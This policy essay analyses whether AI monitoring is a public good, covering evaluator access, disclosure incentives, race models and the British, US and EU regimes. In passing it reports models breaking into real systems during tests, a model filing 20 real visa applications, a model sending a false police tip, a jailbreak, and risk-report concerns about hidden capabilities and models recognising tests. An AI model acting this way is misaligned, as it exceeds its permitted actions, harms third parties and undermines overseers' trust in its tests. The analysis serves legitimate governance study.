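Readers of a summary have to trust whoever wrote it. The US government considered the jailbreak that Amazon found in Fable 5 serious enough to justify export controls. Anthropic said that less capable models could find the same software flaws, and that the technique had not exposed any of Mythos's special hacking skills. Someone who had read only one side's summary could not have told who was right.

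A trusted intermediary can examine the details in confidence and publish its own conclusion. CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers found them extraordinarily strong. That finding would be more credible coming directly from CAISI, since Anthropic was trying to restore confidence in its product. AISI can also be an intermediary, but only if it has access to the model. A good reason to keep dangerous details from the public therefore doesn't by itself justify keeping a model from AISI.

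Summaries are of little use to anyone repairing a flaw, who needs to know exactly where it is. Security researchers commonly tell the software's maker in private, then publish the details once a repair is available or an agreed period has passed. The exclusion described in the September request was also temporary, lasting until US agencies had finished their tests. But those agencies could decide how long Britain's AISI waited. With a fixed deadline, they would still have had a head start, and AISI would have known when its turn would come.

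### Goods that the law makes public

Laws can also open access. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them itself or appoint independent experts to do so. RUSI contrasts these published powers with the US executive order of June, which uses a classified threshold to decide which models the government should see first. The European powers give a regulator access to the model, but do not give the public a right to see it or the regulator's findings.

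A law that requires developers to publish their test results or risk a penalty makes those results a public good. Without the law, a company could exclude others by keeping its results private. Once it has published them, it cannot stop anyone from reading a copy.

Even a streetlight, the textbook example of a public good, depends partly on law. It serves every passer-by because the street is open to everyone, whereas the residents of a private estate with a gate and a guard can keep strangers away from the light. So something can reasonably be called a public good even when only a law makes it one.

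The label is also useful because the economic consequences are the same whatever made the good public. If the law requires an evaluator to publish every report free of charge, the evaluator can no longer cover its costs by selling copies, and readers can free-ride. A government that requires free access therefore needs another source of money, such as a tax or a fee on developers, or evaluators may produce very few reports.

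The law can also make knowledge public while restricting its use. An inventor who wants a patent has to publish an explanation of how the invention works. Anyone may read it, but for up to about 20 years the patent holder can stop others from making or selling the invention. A government could likewise require developers to publish findings about a model while letting them restrict the model itself.

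If governments decide what is excludable, however, calling AI monitoring a public good may simply describe a policy they have chosen. The argument that evaluations should be open because they are public goods is then circular, since they are public goods only if they are open. Such a classification can also go out of date quickly. AISI could test Anthropic's new models before release in June, could not test Mythos 5.1 in September, and could apparently expect access again in October, although the technology for granting access had not changed.

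A better argument for openness starts from non-rivalry, which governments cannot legislate away. Letting one more person read a report costs almost nothing, so keeping people out needs a justification, such as preventing an attack or protecting a trade secret. That justification may be strong for a working jailbreak and weak for the number of times a model completed a simulated attack.

Governments also have less control over who can be excluded than the objection implies. They have the most control over access to a model that runs on its developer's computers. They can keep findings secret, but only until someone publishes them. If the developer responds to a finding by making the model safer for everyone, governments have little practical way to deny a particular country the benefit. For example, the White House could keep Mythos 5.1 from AISI but could not take back what AISI had already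 published about the preview.

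## Is the good the information or the safety it brings?

A warning about a flaw in an AI model is information, while safety is freedom from the harm the flaw could cause. People can have one without the other. A hospital in Dhaka may read the warning but be unable to repair the model, while a bank in Nairobi could benefit from a repair without reading anything. Because governments can withhold findings much more easily than protection, "AI safety" may be a global public good only in the sense of protection.

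### Four statements from 2024

Blomquist and colleagues compare four international statements from 2024 that apply the idea of a global public good to AI. Each gives the term a different meaning.

| Statement | Who wrote it | What it treats as the public good |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai report on AI safety as global public goods (July) | Government and academic institutions | The ability to govern AI |
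| IDAIS Venice statement (September) | AI scientists from China and the West | Safety measures and ways of verifying them |
| Manhattan Declaration (September) | AI researchers and policy specialists | Scientific understanding of AI |
| *Governing AI for Humanity* (September) | A UN advisory body | Pooled knowledge, along with standards and capacity |

The Venice statement, from a series of meetings between leading scientists called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), says the world must "recognize AI safety as a global public good". That sounds like a result, AI that does not cause disasters, but the statement's recommendations are mostly means to that result, such as emergency agreements and funds for research on verification (checking that developers and governments keep their safety promises). Blomquist and colleagues conclude that the statement treats the safety measures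 themselves as public goods.

The Manhattan Declaration, which 21 people signed at the UN General Assembly, is about understanding AI's capabilities and risks, while the Shanghai report is about governing AI. Regulators in one country can learn from rules that worked in another, and everyone else can still learn from them too. The UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI argued that countries duplicate one another's work when they study AI separately, and that pooling scientific knowledge would be a joint investment in a global public good.

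The four groups were not rivals, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported both the Venice and Manhattan texts. But their definitions set different tests of success. Suppose AISI publishes a report showing that a model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and nobody acts on it. The public good in the Manhattan Declaration has grown, because scientific understanding has improved, but nobody is safer.

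### The core good and the tools

Blomquist and colleagues distinguish a core good from the tools that help supply it. The core good is the condition people want, such as a stable climate. The tools include things like an agreement to cut emissions.

A tool can be rival or excludable even when the core good is neither. A dose of measles vaccine is a private good, because only one person can have it and a clinic can refuse to give it. But if enough people are vaccinated, measles stops spreading, which also protects those who aren't.

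In AI, the core good could be safe and controllable systems, with testing, verification and emergency response as tools for providing it. A week of an expert tester's time can then be a private good and still contribute to a public one. Likewise, monitoring is not a public good merely because safety is one.

The classification changes if the core good is shared knowledge of what AI can do. A published evaluation is then part of that good, and the research networks and open platforms that produced it are the tools. Blomquist and colleagues leave open whether scientific understanding is a public good in its own right or a tool for safety, but it can be both. A published test report is non-rival however readers use it, although the safety it brings depends on that use.

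Few taxpayers want test reports for their own sake, so the case for public funding relies mainly on the safety. It has four steps:

1. Monitoring yields reliable information about AI systems.
2. Someone able to act receives the information and acts on it.
3. The action lowers the risk.
4. Lower risk benefits everyone, including those who did not pay.

### How reliable is the information?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most detailed documents of its kind. One section assesses the danger from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that they conceal, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm, and that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment. The section also lists ways it could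 be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, in which case good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe had been low as of July. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough, rather than that Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

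So the reviewers agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but did not accept that its evidence was strong enough. If a smoke alarm might not go off in a fire, its silence is weak evidence that nothing is burning. The reviewers' reason for agreeing may also soon stop applying, because each new model is likely to be more capable than the last.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check the company's reasoning but not most of the facts behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

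METR had much better access when it examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low. But they thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

The public saw less of the evidence this time because Anthropic removed most of what the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the removal. Readers could therefore learn what the evaluators thought but had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

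Other contracts give readers less information. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes exit clauses, which let a developer withhold adverse findings and disclose only that a review took place. If developers used these clauses whenever a review went badly, the published reviews would make the industry look safer than it was. But reviewers can get access without agreeing to an exit clause. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all provided non-public information and let METR publish without their approval.

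Outside scrutiny can also help a developer learn more about its own models. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that, while gathering material to share with METR, the company discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The first search was honest, but preparing for an outside review exposed its gap before the reviewers had reported anything.

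### Does anyone act on it?

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, examines what happened after outsiders published findings about frontier models. The researchers collected evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and specialist organisations. They identified findings that might point to a safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks, then looked for public evidence that companies or governments had responded.

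| What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports, March 2023 to August 2026 | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings that might point to a safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 |

A company's action counted as a response only if it was a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and the company publicly documented it and attributed it to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 significant-risk findings, or 14 per cent, received such a response. Forty of the 211 adverse findings influenced government policy, but only one case involved binding action.

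These figures probably understate how often companies act. If a developer quietly retrained a model, or announced a safeguard without naming the report that prompted it, the study would record no adequate response. Quiet repairs still make people safer, but a bank that has read about a flaw cannot tell whether the developer has fixed it, so the bank may keep using a dangerous model or give up a safe one.

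The rate of response affects whether an evaluation is worth paying for. In the earlier example of ten states, an evaluation cost 20 and was worth 3 to each state, or 30 in all. If that benefit comes entirely from the developer repairing what the evaluators find, the evaluation is worth its cost only if the chance of a repair is at least two in three. At 14 per cent, the expected benefit to all ten states would be 4.2, compared with the cost of 20.

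Some developers do respond in public. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company made after it reported three incidents of its own in July and AISI reported another in August. It attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two weaknesses in the models, including a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It adds that earlier system cards had described both weaknesses, which suggests that disclosure alone had not fixed them.

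Developers' promises are often too vague for outsiders to enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the documents in which companies explain how they will manage serious risks. A company that adopted every leading practice then used by its peers would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. According to the study, the documents made it hard to predict what a company would decide or to determine whether it had kept its commitments. An evaluator may therefore be able to show that a model is dangerous but not that its developer has broken a promise.

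*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a more formal procedure. A developer would document what it did about a finding and why, and send this to both the evaluator and a body that oversees evaluators. The evaluator would then test the system again. The developer and the oversight body would receive the full report, while a business that uses the model would receive the findings relevant to its use, without the developer's trade secrets.

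Under that design, a confidential report could bring more safety than a published one. If only the developer can repair a flaw, requiring the developer to answer the report matters more than letting thousands of other people read it. Publication helps when readers can protect themselves, or when only public pressure will make the developer act.

### Does acting on it lower the risk?

A repair can fail or cause a new fault elsewhere in the system, so *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends that the second round of tests check for new faults as well as the old one. Testing can also do harm, as it did in the four break-ins that Anthropic reviewed.

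Information may increase risk even when it is accurate and people respond to it rationally. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race between teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s* for the winning team.

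A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* if a rival wins without a disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster. The variable *e* is called enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind losing, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that one leads by an amount *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake only by choosing a level below *s* − *d*, so winning is worth slightly less than *s* − *d* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The team behind will therefore accept defeat if

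*s* − *d* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d* ÷ *e*

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without letting the other team overtake it. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.8 allows a safety level of 0.8 and leaves a 20 per cent chance of disaster. A lead of 0.1 leaves a 90 per cent chance. Learning where the teams stand is therefore dangerous when the race is close, though it can reduce the risk when one team is far ahead.

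The authors' general conclusion is that information makes the race more dangerous. For two teams, their equations give these average chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Capabilities between 0 and 2, enmity 1 | Capabilities between 0 and 1, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 42% |

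In both columns the teams are safest when they know nothing, because neither team has reason to think it is behind or that the race is close. But real developers test their own models, so they can't realistically stay ignorant of their own capability. Publishing an evaluation is more like moving from the second row to the third, which raises the danger in the first column and lowers it in the second. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) extended the analysis and also found that the effect of information depends on the conditions of the race.

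The model assumes that a single winner takes everything and that safety always slows development. If developers can catch up later, or if customers avoid unsafe products, developers have less reason to cut corners. The model is also more relevant to some kinds of monitoring than others. A rival may learn who is ahead from a score on a test of AI research ability, but would learn very little from a report that a scheduling agent deleted a hospital's appointments.

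Rivals have sometimes made each other safer by sharing information. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of the Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft with agreed sensors over one another's territory. Such flights can reduce the risk that one side misreads the other's intentions and escalates by mistake. AI monitoring could do the same if a government feared that a rival was secretly far ahead and an inspection showed that it was not. But if the inspection showed a close race, both sides might speed up their AI development.

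### Safety findings that also advance capabilities

In the race model, information changes how much risk developers choose to take. It can also help them build more capable systems. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. Developers can use it to make a model refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model better at following instructions, and so more useful for almost everything.

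Some safety measures need advanced AI to work, and some make AI more advanced. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". For example, research on how a model reaches its answers could help an overseer spot deception and also help a developer build a more powerful model. Developers can exploit this overlap by presenting ordinary product improvements as safety work, which is known as safety-washing.

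Monitoring seems less exposed to this problem than research on training methods. Blomquist and colleagues list testing protocols, incident response plans and tools for detecting harmful content as clearly separable from capabilities. But they count evaluation as entangled with capabilities when it requires sophisticated AI reasoning. For example, a set of hard hacking tasks with automatic scoring can measure how dangerous a model is, but a developer could also use those tasks to train a model to hack better.

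Anthropic's reason for removing evidence from METR's November assessment was that it "could accelerate other AI developers". That worry is plausible because the assessment concerned how AI speeds up AI research, and a description of what works could help other developers do the same. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in removing the evidence, since the same details could help competitors take its customers. Outsiders cannot judge which concern mattered more without seeing the evidence.

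The overlap depends on what people share. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. They consider verification methods and shared protocols relatively suitable for cooperation between rivals today. Tests for chemical, biological or nuclear dangers are harder to share because they may contain national security secrets.

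### Who benefits when the risk falls?

Even a successful repair does not necessarily help everyone. How far the benefit reaches depends on the harm it prevents.

| Harm avoided | Who benefits |
|---|---|
| A pandemic that someone started with help from AI | Nearly everyone |
| An attack through software used in many countries | The software's users and those who depend on them |
| Dangerous medical advice in Swahili | Swahili speakers in several countries |
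| Wrong advice about Danish tenancy law | Tenants and landlords in Denmark |
| Lost appointments at one hospital | That hospital's patients |

A lower risk of pandemics is the clearest case of a global public good. When one country's risk falls, its neighbours' risk falls too, whether or not they paid for the test that led to the repair. Blomquist and colleagues also describe uncontrolled AI systems and systemic failures of AI-reliant infrastructure as borderless risks. People would still benefit unequally from reducing these risks. A country that runs its power grid with AI gains more from a safer grid controller than one that does not, although the second may gain something if it buys electricity from the first.

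Preventing bad advice about Danish tenancy law is a public good within Denmark at most, since it doesn't help a tenant in Kenya. The Swahili example falls between a national and a global good, because several countries use the language and could reasonably share the cost of testing in it.

A flaw that testers find in one country can affect people in others. Suppose a model refuses to explain in English how to make a poison but agrees in Swahili. An attacker in London could translate the request, so Kenyan testers who discovered the weakness would help the rest of the world too. Blomquist and colleagues point to a similar pattern in nuclear power, where the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to safety improvements in the United States that eventually contributed to international standards.

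Protecting some people can also leave others worse off. If banks in rich countries use AI to find and fix their security weaknesses, criminals may attack banks that have not. The total risk could still fall, but a country that paid nothing might face more attacks than before. This is less likely when the developer fixes the model itself, because that protects potential victims everywhere.

A government therefore cannot assume that other governments will test for every risk that matters to it. Several countries have a reason to test whether a model can help start a pandemic, and Denmark may benefit from their work. But they have little reason to check the model's advice to Danish tenants, so Denmark will probably have to pay for that test if it wants one.

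## How states supply monitoring at home

Governments can pay for monitoring with taxes, so Denmark can test a model's advice to tenants without asking each tenant to contribute. Governments can also compel companies to hand over information. Britain, the United States and the EU have used these two powers to very different extents in monitoring AI.

### Taxing and compelling

Suppose a public institute that tests AI models costs 40 million a year, and each of a country's 20 million taxpayers would gain 5 a year from it. A voluntary collection would probably fail, because people could benefit without contributing. A yearly tax of 2 each would pay for the institute and leave everyone 3 better off. The ten states in the earlier example didn't have this option, because no government could tax them all.

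The government still has to guess what the institute is worth to people. If the true figure is 1 rather than 5, the tax leaves everybody worse off by 1.

Governments can use taxes to buy testers' time, computing power and software. Taxes are less useful for obtaining a developer's records of its own near-misses, which it may prefer to keep private. Suppose ten developers each have one near-miss to report. A developer that reports suffers embarrassment and legal risk equivalent to a loss of 2, and its report teaches every developer, including itself, something worth 0.5. Each report is then worth 5 in total, but a developer that reports alone has a net loss of 1.5. If all ten report, each has a net gain of 3, but a developer that keeps quiet while the other nine report gains 4.5.

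A law can make concealing a near-miss worse for a company than reporting it if the expected penalty is more than 1.5. If the authorities would discover only one in ten concealed near-misses, the fine has to be more than 15. If reports also give evidence to people who want to sue, and this raises the cost of reporting from 2 to 4, the fine has to be more than 35. Protecting companies that report from some legal consequences can therefore encourage reporting as much as a larger fine would.

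### Britain

AISI is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so taxpayers pay for its staff and computing. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, and the institute has recruited leading technical staff despite paying less than private companies do.

But AISI cannot require a developer to hand over a model unless Parliament passes a law giving it that power. For 17 days after the White House's request in September, Britain had expert testers but no assurance that they would see the next American model before its release.

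Voluntary access has some advantages. A company that trusts its testers may explain how a model works and help when a test fails, whereas a company under a legal order may provide only the model. A government could still keep the legal power to require access and use it only if cooperation broke down.

Tax money can also pay for testing by private firms. The British government has an £11 million fund for new ways of checking AI systems. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set the requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and that the national accreditation service certify firms that meet them. A power company that commissions a test of its own control system gets most of the benefit, so it has a reason to pay. The case for public money is stronger for shared tools such as Inspect, which any testing firm can use without helping to maintain them.

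### The United States

American taxpayers fund CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 the department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Government scientists would look for security flaws before the companies released the models. The page describing the agreements later disappeared from a government website. ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, citing Reuters, found no clear reason why.

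The executive order of 2 June kept testing voluntary and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). On 29 September the White House announced another order and an accord with AI companies. Robles reported that the vice president would rather work with the companies than regulate them (*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). President Trump has called the accord "morally binding".

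The tone changed on 9 October, the day after Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load and the model found the real one. The department processed none of the applications.

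A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by telling all AI companies to disclose such incidents and correct them. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.) The task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but its statement included no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, citing Axios).

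In the ten-developer example, this corresponds to a law with a stated fine of zero. Companies may comply anyway. The task force's leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", and the June export controls showed that the government could hurt a developer without a new law. But a developer cannot tell what consequences it would face for not reporting, or how late a report can be before officials treat it as concealment.

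Some of these details may be settled soon. The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day window to decide how the government should handle AI. One of its leaders, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build the reporting system. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

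The next day three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has put in place. The visa applications appear to fit this definition, which includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company. The guidance also sets up channels for reporting near-misses to the agencies.

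A duty to report does little good if the company has not noticed the incident. In July another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. Anthropic did not detect this until late September, and told the police in early October. Under the federal guidance, developers should keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what their agents did, which could shorten such delays, but the guidance is voluntary.

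Hoefer also points out that a candid report may help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. The task force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. That would reduce the legal risk of candid reporting, though regulatory leniency alone would not stop a victim from suing.

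### The European Union

The EU relies more on legal requirements. Its AI Act generally requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give businesses that build products on their models information about those models, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

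Developers pay for the tests and paperwork, and the EU budget pays for the AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Whether that is enough to deter concealment depends on how often the Commission would detect it.

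| | Britain | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays** | Taxpayers fund AISI | Taxpayers fund CAISI; developers bear the cost of reporting | Developers pay for required tests; the EU budget funds the AI Office |
| **Who must disclose** | No developer has to give AISI a model | The task force says all AI companies must report incidents; testing before release is voluntary | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable |
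| **Penalty** | None | None stated | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| **Who sees the result** | AISI, and the public when AISI publishes | Mainly federal agencies | Mainly the AI Office; business customers and the public see some of it |

No jurisdiction in the table has both AISI's record of testing and the EU's power to fine. The American column covers only the federal government, but California has passed its own law requiring transparency about the risks of frontier AI (Stanford HAI, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, 2025).

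### Do citizens get what they pay for?

A report that only officials may read is a club good within the state, because any number of officials can use it but the taxpayers who paid for it cannot. How much taxpayers lose by being excluded depends partly on how quickly the developer acts on the report.

Suppose officials learn that a medical model used by a thousand hospitals sometimes recommends a dangerous dose. If the developer repairs it that night, patients at every hospital are safer, even if the report stays secret. But if the repair takes three months, secrecy destroys most of the report's benefit, because the hospitals need to know now so that they can stop using the model for prescriptions.

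The American framework of voluntary rules for testing frontier models shows how small such a club can be. The White House finished it in early August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) had reported that only participating companies would get the details. Those companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

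Axios found in *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) that even the companies consulted on the framework were mostly working from memory. Stan writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A small developer may therefore have to guess how the government will treat its next model, while its largest competitors already know.

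Some of the secrecy has a plausible purpose. The June order classifies the tests of models' hacking abilities and the threshold at which a model comes under the framework. Publishing the test questions would let developers train on them.

That argument does not extend to the whole framework. The order does not classify the framework, which was expected to cover subjects such as confidentiality, intellectual property and which "trusted partners" get early access. Publishing these rules would not reveal test questions. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said only that unclassified material need not be something "we are going to broadcast" to everyone. The government may therefore keep the rules private, but the official did not explain what it would lose by publishing them.

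Citizens can sometimes use the law against their own government's secrecy. Protect Democracy, an American advocacy group, filed a freedom-of-information request and a lawsuit, and received 132 pages of records in September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that the records revealed the government's AI evaluation framework "very partly".

The restrictions may also cover test results. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models, according to Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*. If so, Americans are paying for findings they cannot read. They may still benefit if developers repair the flaws CAISI reports to them. But the Belfer Center researchers could check how companies responded to evaluations only because evaluators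 had published their findings. Outsiders cannot check this when findings are secret, so voters cannot judge whether CAISI's work leads to repairs.

### Companies and charities

Some monitoring reaches the public without tax funding or a legal requirement. Anthropic publishes reports on people who misuse its models, and the September 2026 edition describes a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) says the reports are meant to help governments, security teams and other developers disrupt similar threats. Anthropic's competitors can therefore learn from its investigations for free. Anthropic may also benefit, since the reports can improve its reputation and influence policy, and it chooses which cases to publish.

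Charities supply free tests and tools. Transluce, an American non-profit, studies AI systems and builds tools for overseeing them. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. Transluce took no money from the companies themselves and, as of November 2026, had never carried out a paid evaluation.

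Donors like these overcome free-riding by paying for something that others will use. But donors who work for AI developers may be reluctant to fund an organisation that damages their employer. Transluce accepts no funding that gives a donor control over its findings, and it bars staff with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. These rules protect individual evaluations more than the budget, since a donor who dislikes the results can still stop giving. Charities also have no more power than AISI to demand access to a model.

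### Do companies have enough reason to disclose?

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a respectable economic argument in 1981 that competition can lead companies to disclose fully without a law. Suppose three developers' models would score 90, 60 and 30 for safety, and customers know these scores but not which model would get which. If all three companies stay silent, customers assume 60 for each. The best company gains by publishing its 90. Customers then assume an average of 45 for the other two, so the second company gains by publishing its 60. Customers can then infer that the third company's model would score 30, even if that company stays silent.

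The argument assumes that customers care about the information, that they can trust it, and that publishing it costs little. It is weaker when AI harms people other than the customer. A firm choosing a chatbot to write advertisements may not pay extra for evidence that the model refuses to help build a weapon.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers have produced since 2023, is one way to check the argument. It scores companies out of 100, with one point for each item they disclose adequately, such as the computing power used for training or a policy on reporting misuse. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies.

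| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 |

IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Such a wide gap suggests that silence isn't a reliable sign of poor performance, or that customers don't punish companies for it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

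The fall in scores since 2024 is weaker evidence of growing secrecy than it looks, because the researchers kept only nine of the 100 items unchanged and made several others stricter. They also added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. Only seven companies prepared their own reports, down from 14, and companies that do so tend to score higher. Still, some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, and Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

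Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Wan and colleagues explain that good capability results help sell a model, whereas reporting risks could increase a company's liability. Companies also disclosed little about how people used their models, scoring an average of 25 per cent on that subject. The capability tests were often of limited use to outsiders because only two companies released enough code and prompts for others to repeat them.

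Companies disclose more when their customers want the information. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosures about data, computing and other inputs. Business buyers may ask harder questions than people choosing a chatbot for themselves. IBM earned a near-perfect score, but frontier developers might lose more by disclosing as much. IBM put the total cost of the model it described at about $10 million, and a company that has spent far more may have more valuable secrets to protect.

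Outside pressure also helps. After the researchers sent companies their first scores for the 2025 edition, the companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures, and the average score rose by almost ten points. A small university team achieved this without the power to issue fines, but ten of the 23 companies it approached were able to stay out of the index.

The index does not show how well compulsion works. The researchers collected most of their information in mid-2025, before the Commission could impose fines under the AI Act. Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than others, but this may be because more open companies were more willing to sign.

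Private incentives therefore seem strong enough to get companies to run tests that advertise a model and to give business customers the answers they insist on. Companies have less incentive to produce evidence of risk, and the least to report near-misses. A legal duty to report near-misses could supply the missing incentive if companies also have to keep adequate records and expect to be penalized for hiding near-misses.

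## What changes between states

A national law on near-misses binds only companies within the state's jurisdiction. No authority can impose the same duty on every state, or tax states to pay for a shared testing institute. Wulfsohn (2016) made this point about safe superintelligent AI in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, arguing that governments can supply public goods quite well at home, but no global government can impose laws on countries and enforce them. Countries therefore supply many global public goods, such as lower carbon emissions, only in part or not at all.

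International bodies have some power over states, but not enough to solve this problem. The United Nations charges its members dues, but a member that falls two years behind normally loses only its vote in the General Assembly. The UN Security Council can make binding decisions, but the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, can each veto them. The EU is the closest to an exception. Its 27 members accepted the Commission's authority by treaty, so the Commission can fine a developer on behalf of all of them, but a member can still leave, as Britain did.

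### Each state counts its own benefit

In the earlier example of ten developers with one near-miss each, a report cost the company that filed it 2 and taught every developer something worth 0.5. Suppose that five of the developers are in one country and five in another, and that each government considers only its own companies. A report is then worth 2.5 to the companies in the country where it is filed and costs one of them 2, so that country's government would find it barely worth requiring.

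A country with only three of the ten developers would not require reports, because each report would cost 2 and bring its companies only 1.5, even though it would be worth 5 to all ten developers combined. If every developer were in a different country, no government would require a report, and each country would miss the net gain of 3 that a common rule would bring. Governments would be more willing to require reports if they also counted the benefit to the public, but each would still leave out the benefit to foreigners.

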